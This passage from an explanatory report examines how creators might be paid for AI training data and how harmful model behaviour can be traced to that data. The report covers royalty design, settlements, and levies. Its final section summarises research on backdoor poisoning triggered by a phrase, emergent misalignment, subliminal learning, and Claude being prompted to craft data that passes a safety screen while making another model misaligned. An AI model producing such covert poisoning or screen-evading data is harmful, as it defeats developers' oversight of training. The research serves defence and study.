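A typical artist in the first experiment has a ratio of 0.05, so informativeness is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 2.4%. At a ratio of 1 and the same risk aversion, informativeness is 0.5 and the rate is 25%.

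| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate, risk aversion 1 | Royalty rate, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| No noise | 1 | 100% | 50% |

If the platform credits $10,000 of its revenue to a catalogue, the creator receives a royalty of $238 at the typical ratio or $2,500 at a ratio of 1. The fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the 22 artists should rely mainly on royalties at a risk aversion of 2, and that the classical musician should do so only at a risk aversion of 1 or less.

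A platform that cared only about profit would not follow this rule. In the model, it would pay a fixed fee however accurate the scores were. The creator must receive enough to agree to the deal, and uncertain royalties are worth less to a cautious creator than a fixed sum with the same average. The platform has to make up the difference:

extra fee = ½ × risk aversion × (royalty rate)² × variance of the credited revenue

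Suppose money is measured in thousands of dollars, a creator's risk aversion is 2, and the credited revenue has a variance of 4. A 25% royalty then costs the platform an extra ½ × 2 × 0.25² × 4 = 0.25, or $250. The platform gets nothing in return for this $250, which a fixed fee would avoid.

The royalty rule comes from a separate goal, that payments should rise and fall with true contributions. A regulator or a collecting society might want this even if a platform does not. The rates depend on the weight given to that goal. Zhang and colleagues set the weight to 1, and doubling it would double every rate in the table that is not already at its limit. The 2.4% and 25% rates are therefore better evidence of how quickly noise weakens the case for royalties than of what the rates in a real contract should be.

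In an extension of the model, creators work harder when royalties are higher. The best royalty rate for three example creators is then about 98%, up from at most 38% under the basic rule. This is a serious argument for paying royalties even when the scores are noisy, but it assumes the scores are right on average. Given the reversed signs in the experiments, there is little reason to assume that.

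Platforms may also have little reason to improve their scores. In the model, when several platforms compete for exclusive rights, a platform with less accurate attribution earns nothing from improving it until it overtakes the leader. By the researchers' measure, the methods they tested on audio deliver about 10% of the possible benefit of perfect attribution. To deliver half, the methods would need signal-to-noise ratios 25 to 40 times as high.

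### Smoothed scores

A creator who can alter the scores before the platform uses them may gain without raising the average. Suppose the true monthly scores are 0, 10 and 20, and the creator reports 8, 10 and 12. The total payment is the same and the income is much steadier, which a cautious creator prefers, but the monthly payments no longer follow the creator's contribution.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of smoothing is profitable at any royalty rate above zero, so changing the rate or the fixed fee cannot prevent it. They recommend that the platform, an auditor or a collecting society calculate the scores. If the platform does, it has another conflict of interest, since lower scores would reduce the royalties it pays.

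A statistical test can detect some smoothing afterwards. With at least 50 reports, it has a 95% chance of detecting that a creator has moved every score 30% closer to the average. If creators report monthly, collecting 50 reports takes more than four years. The test also wouldn't detect changes a creator makes to the music itself to raise its scores, as attackers did with training data in the experiments described earlier.

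### Paying for sources retrieved at answer time

Attribution is easier when a system looks up sources while answering a question. The system has a list of the sources it retrieved, which is usually short. A developer can test one source by removing it and generating the answer again, without retraining the model. Six sources have only 64 possible combinations, so the developer can even calculate exact Shapley values.

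Repeating it for every question would still be expensive. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, reduce the cost with a method that does not regenerate the answer at all:

1. A language model divides the finished answer into key points.
2. It scores how well each source supports each point.
3. The value of a group of sources is the sum, over all the points, of the best score in the group.
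4. A short calculation gives each source's exact Shapley value.

The calculation splits each level of support equally among the sources whose scores reach it. Suppose sources A and B support one point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. They split the first 0.6 equally and A gets the remaining 0.3, so A receives 0.6 in total and B receives 0.3. If only source C supports the answer's other point, with a score of 0.8, C receives the full 0.8.

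| Source | First point | Second point | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 35% |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 18% |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 47% |

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three collections, with six candidate sources per question. Two people marked which sources were relevant. On one collection, MuSiQUE, the sources MaxShapley ranked highest overlapped with the ones they marked by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the full Shapley calculation.

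These tests show that the method finds relevant sources, but they are weaker evidence that it sets the right amounts. The researchers also compared its rankings with those of the full calculation. Agreement was strong on two collections and moderate on MS MARCO, where the sources sometimes confused even people. The full calculation is an imperfect standard because it relies on a language model to grade whole answers. In one example, that model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent.

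The order of the sources also mattered. In a small test with another language model, overlap with the human choices was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before each scoring step, so no publisher regularly benefits from its place in the list.

MaxShapley measures only how much retrieved pages support an answer, so a retrieved astronomy page earns credit for stating the moon's diameter even if the model had already learned it in training. That may be acceptable for a contract under which publishers sell the use of their pages as evidence, but it does not pay the authors from whom the model learned the fact.

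Patel and colleagues name Gist, an AI search engine run by the startup ProRata, as one of several services that promise to pay publishers. They describe the payment rules as opaque and see no clear evidence that payments depend on a source's relevance to the answer.

### Commercial schemes in music

Most music companies that advertise attribution make the harder claim that they can trace a generated song to the music in a model's training data. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* distinguishes companies like Sureel and Musical AI, which promise to track influence within a model, from those like LANDR, which divide money by each contributor's share of the dataset.

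Sureel works with STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. STIM introduced a licence for AI companies in September 2025, and its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users generate songs. A STIM executive told Euronews (2025) that AI companies pay through a mix of licence fees and revenue shares.

Only part of the money songwriters receive under STIM's licence depends on attribution. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. For generated music, it plans to pay according to each work's influence on the output. Where attribution is not reliable enough, it will instead pay by a rule based on how the AI service used the works in training.

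Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the AI company must hire an approved attribution provider and report which recordings influenced its output and by how much. According to a patent, Sureel's system has to run during training, so developers cannot simply apply it to a model they have already trained. During training, it learns numbers that help estimate each work's percentage of influence.

STIM itself calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly reports to evaluate the technology. These reports can reveal unstable or absurd scores, but to check whether the percentages are right, someone would have to retrain a licensed model without some of the catalogues, as Zhang and colleagues did. That should be affordable for a small model.

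Sureel's independence is also in question. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes neutral, third-party attribution as central to the licence. In June 2026, Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform. Even so, Warner, which owns a large music catalogue, would control a system that helps determine how much its competitors' catalogues earn.

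Musical AI has a similar arrangement with SOCAN, a Canadian royalty society with more than 200,000 members. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that SOCAN will list the company as an approved provider. Creators choose whether to take part, and Musical AI reports each work's influence on a generated track for use in calculating royalties. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) presents payment as a later step.

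Global News reports that Musical AI promises "precise percentage breakdowns" of which training materials influenced an output. A precise score can still be inaccurate. EK-FAC can also produce a score with many decimal places, but it got the direction wrong for six of 22 artists. Zhang and colleagues did not test Sureel's or Musical AI's systems, which may be better or worse than the academic methods. Neither system appears to have been independently tested against retraining.

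Unchained Music quotes Andrew Sanchez, the chief executive of the music generator Udio, as saying that assigning a percentage of an output to a training work "just doesn't make sense". His reason is that a model learns an abstract understanding of music and does not stitch recordings together. Researchers can still measure a catalogue's effect by removing it and training the model again. But he has a point about percentages, because the effects of removing each catalogue need not add up to 100%. Any percentage on a royalty statement therefore also depends on a rule that somebody chose for dividing the total.

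## How can contributors be paid when individual shares cannot be measured?

In July 2026, a US court approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering 482,460 books, although nobody had estimated how much any of them affected a model. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The authors sued because Anthropic had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Payment depends on whether Anthropic copied a book, so the settlement did not require an estimate of each book's effect.

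### About $3,000 per book

The Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. Silicon Canals reports that this is before costs, lawyers' fees and any division among several owners, and that owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by mid-April. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

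According to the *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, a qualifying book must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and Anthropic must have downloaded it from the pirate libraries LibGen or PiLiMi. The owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* adds that registration must have come before the download or within three months of publication. The list of qualifying books covers only about 7% of the roughly seven million books Anthropic downloaded, some of them duplicates.

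The registration rule follows from the Copyright Act. An owner who registers in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, and the court does not have to apportion the infringer's profits. These damages are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The settlement pays about four times the $750 minimum. It avoids a calculation that nobody could make, as does the fixed minimum that Congress adopted after *Paroline*.

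The $3,000 settles a piracy claim and is not a market price for training data. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup had already ruled that companies may train on books they bought legally but may not use pirated ones. A pirated book therefore qualified even if Anthropic never trained on it, while the author of a legally bought book received nothing for it under the settlement, however much it influenced Claude. The settlement covers only past conduct, and authors can still sue over what Claude produces.

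Authors and publishers often share the rights to a book. Alsup delayed his preliminary approval partly because he wanted clearer rules for splitting the money, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025). For trade and university press books, the default became an equal split, but claimants can change it if their contract differs. An equal split gives each side about $1,500 per book before deductions.

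Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to the settlement, which pays the same amount for each work regardless of how well it sold. Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that she overruled all 53 objections and found that the settlement treats class members equitably.

### What a levy averages away

A settlement pays for past copying. For continuing use, copyright owners often rely on collective licensing, in which a collecting society sells one licence covering many works and divides the income by a rule. Under a levy, the law sets the charge and users need no licence.

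The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 created a levy on private copying of music. Manufacturers and importers pay 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital media. The Act then fixes each group's share. From every $1 million available for distribution:

| Group | Amount |
|---|---|
| Songwriters | $166,667 |
| Music publishers | $166,667 |
| Session musicians and backing singers | $26,667 |
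| Featured performers | $256,000 |
| Record companies | $384,000 |

Within most of these groups, individual payments depend on a recording's sales or, for songs, on both sales and broadcasts. Nobody counts home copies, so a record that sells well but is rarely copied earns too much, while an old record that collectors often copy but shops no longer sell earns too little. Some buyers also subsidise others, since someone who records only their own band pays the same levy as someone who copies a hundred albums.

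Averaging saves the cost of monitoring people's homes, and most of the errors may be small. Charging the levy on the wrong products can do more damage. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the levy did not apply to an early MP3 player because the player copied music from computers, which the Act exempts. The levy therefore missed the technology that was replacing the recorders it taxed. A charge on AI training could fail in the same way if it applied only to one kind of product, such as chatbot subscriptions.

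### India's mandatory licence

The most detailed government proposal for AI training is India's *One Nation, One License, One Payment*, published in December 2025 by a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). It rejects individual licences because the internet may contain work by a billion copyright owners, and because developers could avoid licensing by using collections that others have already scraped. It also cites scholars who consider it very challenging to pay for a work in proportion to its contribution.

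Under the committee's plan, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) describes how the money would move:

1. A developer that sells an AI system pays a fixed percentage of the system's global gross revenue to a new central body. A government-appointed committee sets the percentage and revises it every three years.
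2. The central body divides the money among classes of work, such as text and music, according to how much of each the developer reports having used.
3. A society for each class pays the owners who have registered their works, either pro rata or according to the works' value.

If a society divides its money equally among registered works, then

payment per work = revenue × royalty rate × share of the class ÷ number of registered works

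Suppose a system earns $10 billion, the rate is 1% and text receives 60% of the money. If three million texts were registered, each would earn $20. If only 300,000 were registered, each would earn $200, even though the developer had used the same texts in the same way. An author's income would depend heavily on how many others registered.

The second step also needs a common unit for novels, photographs and songs. Counting files would favour photographers, and counting bytes would favour film studios. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objects that the plan would reward quantity over quality. For example, an author could register ten short books instead of one long one.

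Critics also dispute the use of global revenue. In *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Banerjee (2026) argues that such a royalty would poorly reflect the actual use of copyrighted works. CCIA compares it to a digital services tax that would fall mainly on American companies. The charges would also add up if other countries copied the idea, since fifty countries each charging 2% of global revenue would together take all of it.

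Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) describes verifying the owners of billions of pieces of data as practically impossible. The plan would, however, require developers, who hold the records, to disclose a summary of their training data and to prove any claim that they did not use someone's work.

Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, thinks large music labels and publishers would receive nearly all the benefit. He also questions whether a government can require a licence for something that may not infringe copyright, and says the plan is better described as a tax on AI developers. If it is a tax, he sees no reason to spend the proceeds only on copyright owners. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) supports the shift from permission to payment based on revenue but similarly criticises who gets paid.

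When Scaria wrote, the news agency ANI had already sued OpenAI over this question in the Delhi High Court, in November 2024. Justice Amit Bansal has since given the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call it a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The proposed royalty looks more like a tax the more training Indian law allows without permission.

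No royalty rate exists yet. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee's second paper was still not ready, though the government had expected it by February. That paper is supposed to deal with copyright in AI outputs, so publishing it would not settle the training royalty.

### Revenue shares in Europe

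GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, proposed a revenue share in September 2024. A company that offers a music generator would pay 30% of its net income from the service, subject to a minimum. It would owe more when people used the generated music afterwards, for example on a streaming service.

This is one society's offer, so a developer can refuse it and risk a lawsuit. GEMA's bargaining position improved in November 2025, when the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that its models had memorised. But because the ruling concerned memorised lyrics, it does not show that 30% is the right price for songs a model has not memorised.

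The European Parliament took a different position from the Indian committee. In March 2026, it passed a non-binding resolution that called for fair payment for training but rejected a global licence in return for a flat fee. The resolution contains no formula, and the European Commission would have to propose any law. But voluntary licensing could leave less commercially visible works unlicensed, according to an earlier study for the Parliament cited by DPIIT.

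### Payment for a service

India's plan needs new legislation, but Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* that American courts could order payment under unjust enrichment, a doctrine they already use. They fear that copyright law will either treat training as infringement, with penalties that could end AI development, or treat it as fair use, leaving creators with nothing.

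Under the law of unjust enrichment, someone who unfairly benefits at another person's expense must pay for the benefit. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give the example of Dr. Alice, who treats Bob after he faints in the street. Bob did nothing wrong and never agreed to pay, but he owes her the normal price of the treatment. He owes it even if the treatment fails, because the benefit he received was her service.

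They apply the same reasoning to training. If creators supplied a service, a court need only find that they made their work available and that developers wanted it. It need not ask whether a particular text was instrumental in training or how much it influenced the model. Every author in the 100-document example could claim a fee, although each document's leave-one-out effect is zero.

The argument removes the need to prove an effect, but it may not remove the need to prove use. Dr. Alice can charge Bob because she treated him, while another doctor who was on duty nearby cannot. An author whose book never entered the training data seems more like the second doctor, so a claimant would probably still need the developer's records or a rule that shifts the burden of proof.

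Developers could also reply that authors gave their work away. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that a homeowner who installs security cameras cannot charge the neighbours for the extra safety, because the homeowner chose to act without arranging payment. They argue that authors are different because third parties uploaded many of the works, publishing something for readers is not consent to every commercial use, and most authors could not have foreseen AI training when they wrote. The last reason is weaker for recent work, since authors who publish online today know that developers may train on it.

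A related rule would favour professionals, because courts usually assume that they expect payment and that amateurs do not. A reporter could claim, but a blogger might not be able to. This would make the scheme cheaper to run, but it would exclude many people, such as a nurse who wrote the only good guide to a rare disease in her spare time.

### Preemption by copyright law

The most serious legal obstacle is preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act blocks state-law claims equivalent to the rights the Act grants, including the right to make copies. A claim can survive if it contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

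Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan try to meet this test by dividing AI development into three stages. Developers copy works when they assemble a dataset, and a finished model may copy them in its output. They argue that training, the stage in between, involves no copying, distribution or derivative work. If so, a claim about training alone is not equivalent to a copyright claim.

That division is hard to maintain in practice. According to Ikigai Law, the Indian committee found that developers make multiple temporary copies during training itself. A court that accepted this description might decide that the claim is really a copyright claim.

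American precedent offers limited support too. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, sought payment for labour that Google had allegedly taken. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan read the decision as a criticism of how Genius had worded its complaint, and believe a better complaint could succeed. They may be right, but a claim for payment for the unauthorised use of a text is still very close to what copyright law already covers.

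### Setting the price

Even if a claim survived, the court would have to set a price. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would use the fee the parties would have agreed on if they had been able to bargain, which they admit is highly speculative. The fee must be low enough for developers to keep training, since otherwise there would have been no deal.

The size of a work's contribution, set aside earlier in the argument, matters again here. In the 100-document example, a developer would pay almost nothing for one document if it already had the other 99. If all 100 owners bargained together and the fact was worth $1,000 to the developer, they could demand up to $1,000. The court would have to decide which negotiation to imagine. DPIIT's paper cites Sy Damle, a former US Copyright Office official, who told Congress that no single owner could demand more than nominal compensation because the supply of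 training data is so large.

Courts could base the amount on real licences, but these are often secret and cover large archives. The *Bartz* settlement is a poor guide because Anthropic was also paying to avoid much larger statutory damages. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan have found a way for a court to order payment without measuring influence, but the court would still have to make assumptions about influence to calculate the amount.

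### Proof for a whole class

Acting together may give owners a stronger legal case as well as more bargaining power. If the owners of the 100 documents sue as a class, the class can pass the but-for test even though no single owner can. Similarly, a developer's revenue might depend heavily on novels as a group but not measurably on any one novel.

Proof for the group as a whole would also take much less computation. With 100,000 authors, individual tests would require at least 100,000 retrained models, but a group test might need only one model trained without any of their books, plus a few repetitions to average out retraining noise.

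American procedure limits this approach. A federal court may not use a class action to expand anyone's legal rights, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court held that every class member must have suffered a concrete injury to recover damages. If the law requires each author to prove an effect and each effect is zero, joining the claims does not help. Group proof works better where the right does not depend on an individual effect, as with statutory damages, or where a legislature creates a payment for the group.

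A judge must also certify the class before such a case can go to trial. For damages claims, questions common to the class must outweigh individual ones. *Bartz* was well suited to certification because Anthropic had taken the books from the same libraries, and book numbers and registration records identified the works. Even so, eWeek's *Judge Preliminarily Accepts $1.5B Settlement for Authors in Anthropic Case* reports opposition from technology groups, which said certification would put overwhelming pressure on companies to settle without proof of actual harm, and from creative-sector groups, which feared endless disputes over ownership.

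Claims about a model's effects would raise more individual questions. Llama 2 memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, so each author's claim about memorisation may be different. Outputs also depend on what each user asks. A chatbot that reduces sales of travel guides may have no effect on sales of poetry.

### Standing in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*

Some claims fail before a court considers any of this because the claimant lacks standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury or a sufficient risk of one. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, two online news publishers alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. They sued under a law against removing such information, not for ordinary copyright infringement.

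Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the publishers had not shown that anyone had received a copy of their articles with the information missing. She also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles, given how much other material it had learned from. In her view, their real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying, which this law did not address.

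Her reasoning makes it harder to sue a developer that has trained on more data, because each claimant's work is then less likely to appear in an output. Attribution decay has a similar effect under the but-for test. But another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, allowed a similar claim by the news site The Intercept to proceed. *Raw Story* also does not prevent owners from suing for unauthorised copying, which courts have long recognised as an injury in itself.

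### Distinctive creators

Equal payments are unfair to people whose work is unusually valuable. Suppose nine creators each contribute $100 of value to a model and a tenth contributes $1,100. An equal split of the $2,000 gives everyone $200. The alternative is to pay by attribution score. Suppose the available scores are right on average but typically off by $400.

| Payment rule | Error for each of the nine | Error for the tenth | Typical error across all ten (root mean square) |
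|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $100 too much | $900 too little | $300 |
| Noisy score | About $400 either way | About $400 either way | $400 |

The equal split is more accurate for the group as a whole, which is the best reply to the objection. The reply is only partial, because the tenth creator is still right to prefer the scores. When scores are as noisy as those in the music experiments described earlier, paying by score may replace one large, predictable injustice with many random ones. In this example, the equal split would lose its advantage if the typical error in the scores fell below $300.

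A scheme could also pay more for more valuable works. Under the Indian plan, a society might consider a work's "general standing or market value", according to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026). Market value is easier to observe than influence but is a poor substitute for it. The specialist's manual in the earlier example might sell 300 copies and still be a model's only source on a rare disease, while a bestselling thriller might add very little that the model could not learn from other works.

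Another option is to let distinctive creators leave and negotiate for themselves. If the tenth creator leaves, the remaining $900 gives the other nine exactly $100 each. Members of the *Bartz* class could opt out and bring their own lawsuits, but India's plan would remove this choice. The right to leave is worth little if the developer can legally train without permission or find copies of the same material elsewhere on the web.

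## Can attribution show who is responsible for a model's harmful behaviour?

A developer fixing a harmful behaviour and a victim seeking compensation for it may both want to know which training data it came from. If removing 30,000 examples solves the problem, it hardly matters to the developer that some were harmless. The victim, however, has to show that a particular person's contribution caused a particular harm and, under most legal rules, that the person was at fault. Researchers have traced several harmful behaviours to training data, but their evidence usually concerns large groups of examples and rarely identifies a person.

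### Confirming a diagnosis by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a harmful behaviour that arose by accident in the language model OLMo 2 7B. Late in training, the model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, such as writing false information about a competitor. It did so only if the request also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The change came from a training stage that used about 378,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

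The researchers averaged the difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) between complying and refusing. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between each pair's two answers matched this average. They then changed the data, repeated the training stage and tested the model on 120 requests.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
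|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 language models that generated it | 84% |

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer declined. Goodfire suspects that many of the labels were wrong, and the improvement after swapping them supports this. The diagnosis is useful, but it identifies hardly anyone a victim could sue except the developer, because language models wrote the answers and the developer assembled the dataset.

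Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and another language model judged about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions to be misaligned. They then ranked the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and trained again, with 12 runs per experiment.

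| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the rate by only 5 percentage points. The training examples were redundant, since a random 5% of the full set (about 295 examples) caused slightly more misalignment than the full set did. As with the 100 documents that state the same fact, many small groups of examples are each enough to cause the behaviour, so no single example is necessary.

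Some examples had more effect than others, however. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points. Dividing blame equally among the people who wrote the advice would therefore be inaccurate. The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores worked best for filtering the data of the model they came from, so an adviser whose text contributed most to the harm in one model might contribute much less in another.

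An example's influence also depends on more than how bad its advice is. The safety classifier WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly in a mixture of the two. EK-FAC was worse at separating them but at least as good for choosing which examples to remove.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution for a single answer tends to find texts with similar wording. They instead estimate each training example's influence on a pattern of activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". They tested the method on four datasets, each made up of half harmless and half misaligned examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every case. This helps a developer who wants to change a model's general tendencies. But a victim normally complains about one answer, and data that strengthened the trait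 in general may have had little effect on that answer.

### Behaviours with no particular source

Removing the training data that attribution ranks highest does not always remove a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a version of OLMo 3 7B that they had fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this was no better than removing the same number of examples at random. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

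One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained words to that effect, yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say it any less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours in earlier training, as part of a general assistant character that almost any later training could bring out.

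Some of the same methods worked well when the harmful data formed a distinct block. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
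| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A classifier that reads the model's activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that reads each example | 5,837 | 0% |

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that removing selected tokens is less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. If a trait comes from nearly all the data, no one contributor is to blame for it, even though a ranking by attribution score will always put some document first.

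Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that such rankings can also help choose which training examples to rewrite. They studied whether four language models say when a question has no reliable answer. Deleting the most influential 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour much more, and was more effective than rewriting random examples.

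That helps a developer but is poor evidence in court, because the but-for test concerns what would have happened without the original text, and rewriting also adds new content. A document may be a good place to insert a correction even if it did not cause the error.

### When 250 documents are enough

Blame is more plausible when a model learns something from a few documents that it would not learn from the rest of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

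The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

This is the opposite of attribution decay. A likely reason is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model a different response to it.

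The main experiments tested a fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, so one planted early in training may not last.

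Suppose an attack needs 200 documents and one attacker plants 250. The attacker is a but-for cause if the court treats the documents as one contribution, like the publisher's archive in the earlier example. If five attackers independently plant 50 documents each, all five pass the NESS test, but none is a but-for cause, because the other four still planted 200.

Some methods are good at finding poisoned data. In *TraceGuard* (2026), removing the examples the method selected suppressed attacks nearly as well as removing every poisoned example, while removing the same number at random did not. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding known harmful examples in a mixed fine-tuning set.

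Attribution methods identify a document, not its author. If the document came from an anonymous web page, a claimant would need ordinary investigation to find out who wrote it, and would still have to prove what the author knew or intended.

### Data that conceal their effect

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that have no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal.

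Nobody reading the numbers would see the connection, and a method that compares texts would find no resemblance between the numbers and an answer about cats. To find the connection, an investigator would have to know which model generated the data and what instructions it had.

The effect is fragile, however. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights instead of only the few that LoRA adds. It also mostly disappeared when the student's opening instruction differed between training and testing. In one experiment, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, 50.4% did with the instruction used in training, but only 12.9% did with no instruction.

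Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A safety screen can miss harmful data even when it is designed to detect them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. If such data were in a real training set, an investigator might struggle to distinguish them from stories by honest writers.

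Harmless data can also contribute to a harmful behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A developer who tested only the poisoned data might conclude that it was safe.

Interactions like this make it hard to assign shares. Suppose the chance of a harmful behaviour depends on two datasets as follows:

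| Training data | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 0% |
| Poisoned dataset only | 5% |
| Clean dataset only | 0% |
| Both | 90% |

With both datasets present, removing the poisoned one lowers the chance by 90 percentage points and removing the clean one lowers it by 85. These leave-one-out effects add up to 175 points, nearly twice the total. The Shapley value gives 47.5 points to the poisoned dataset and 42.5 to the clean one, so the innocent contributor would receive 47% of the blame.

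The arithmetic is correct, because both datasets were necessary for most of the risk. But a fair division of blame also depends on fault, which neither calculation measures. A court in a negligence case would normally ask who acted wrongfully before dividing the damages, and the author of the clean data would owe nothing.

### The case for holding the developer responsible

Sometimes an unwanted behaviour comes from the developer's own choices. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

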